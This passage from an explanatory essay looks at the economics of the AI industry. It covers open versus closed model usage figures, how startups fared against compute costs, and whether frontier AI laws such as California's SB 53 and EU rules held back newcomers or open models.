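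Other figures from late 2025 vary considerably by source. OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz found that open models handled about a third of OpenRouter's traffic. Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, surveyed American businesses and found that open models' share of their use had fallen from 19 percent to 11 percent in a year. Each investor's result suits its investments, but the two also looked at different customers. A programmer who uses OpenRouter can change models by editing one line of code, while a bank may need months of approvals. Neither source counts models that people run on their own computers, so both probably understate the use of open models.

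All of this predates Kimi K3 and the shift of American companies towards Chinese models in 2026. It also predates every American frontier law, so regulation can't explain why closed models earned nearly all the money. Better explanations are that closed models were somewhat more capable, that businesses trusted the sellers, and that many people prefer not to run their own servers. Closed companies kept growing as open models improved. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $5 billion in August 2025 to about $65 billion in August 2026.

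Newcomers have mostly failed because of the cost of computing. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build a leading model, and by March 2024 Microsoft had hired most of its staff. Amazon hired the leaders of Adept, another startup, that June. No frontier law was in force in the United States or Europe at the time.

Other newcomers have done well since. Moonshot, founded in 2023, came close to matching the best American models in three years. Reflection raised $2 billion in October 2025, about a week after California passed SB 53, and has since published a model. Its investors evidently didn't think the new law would ruin it. Meta rejoined the leading developers and published a large open model while the law was in force. This doesn't prove that the rules were harmless, because companies that were never founded don't appear in the figures. A single year is also too short to show much,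 and the strictest rules are still proposals.

In one clear case, European customers lost access to an open model. In September 2024 Meta published versions of Llama 3.2 that could interpret images, but the licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation. The main obstacle was reportedly data protection law, which limited how Meta could train on Europeans' posts and photographs, and it had little to do with rules about catastrophic risk. European startups couldn't legally build on models that American startups could use, while Meta lost very little.
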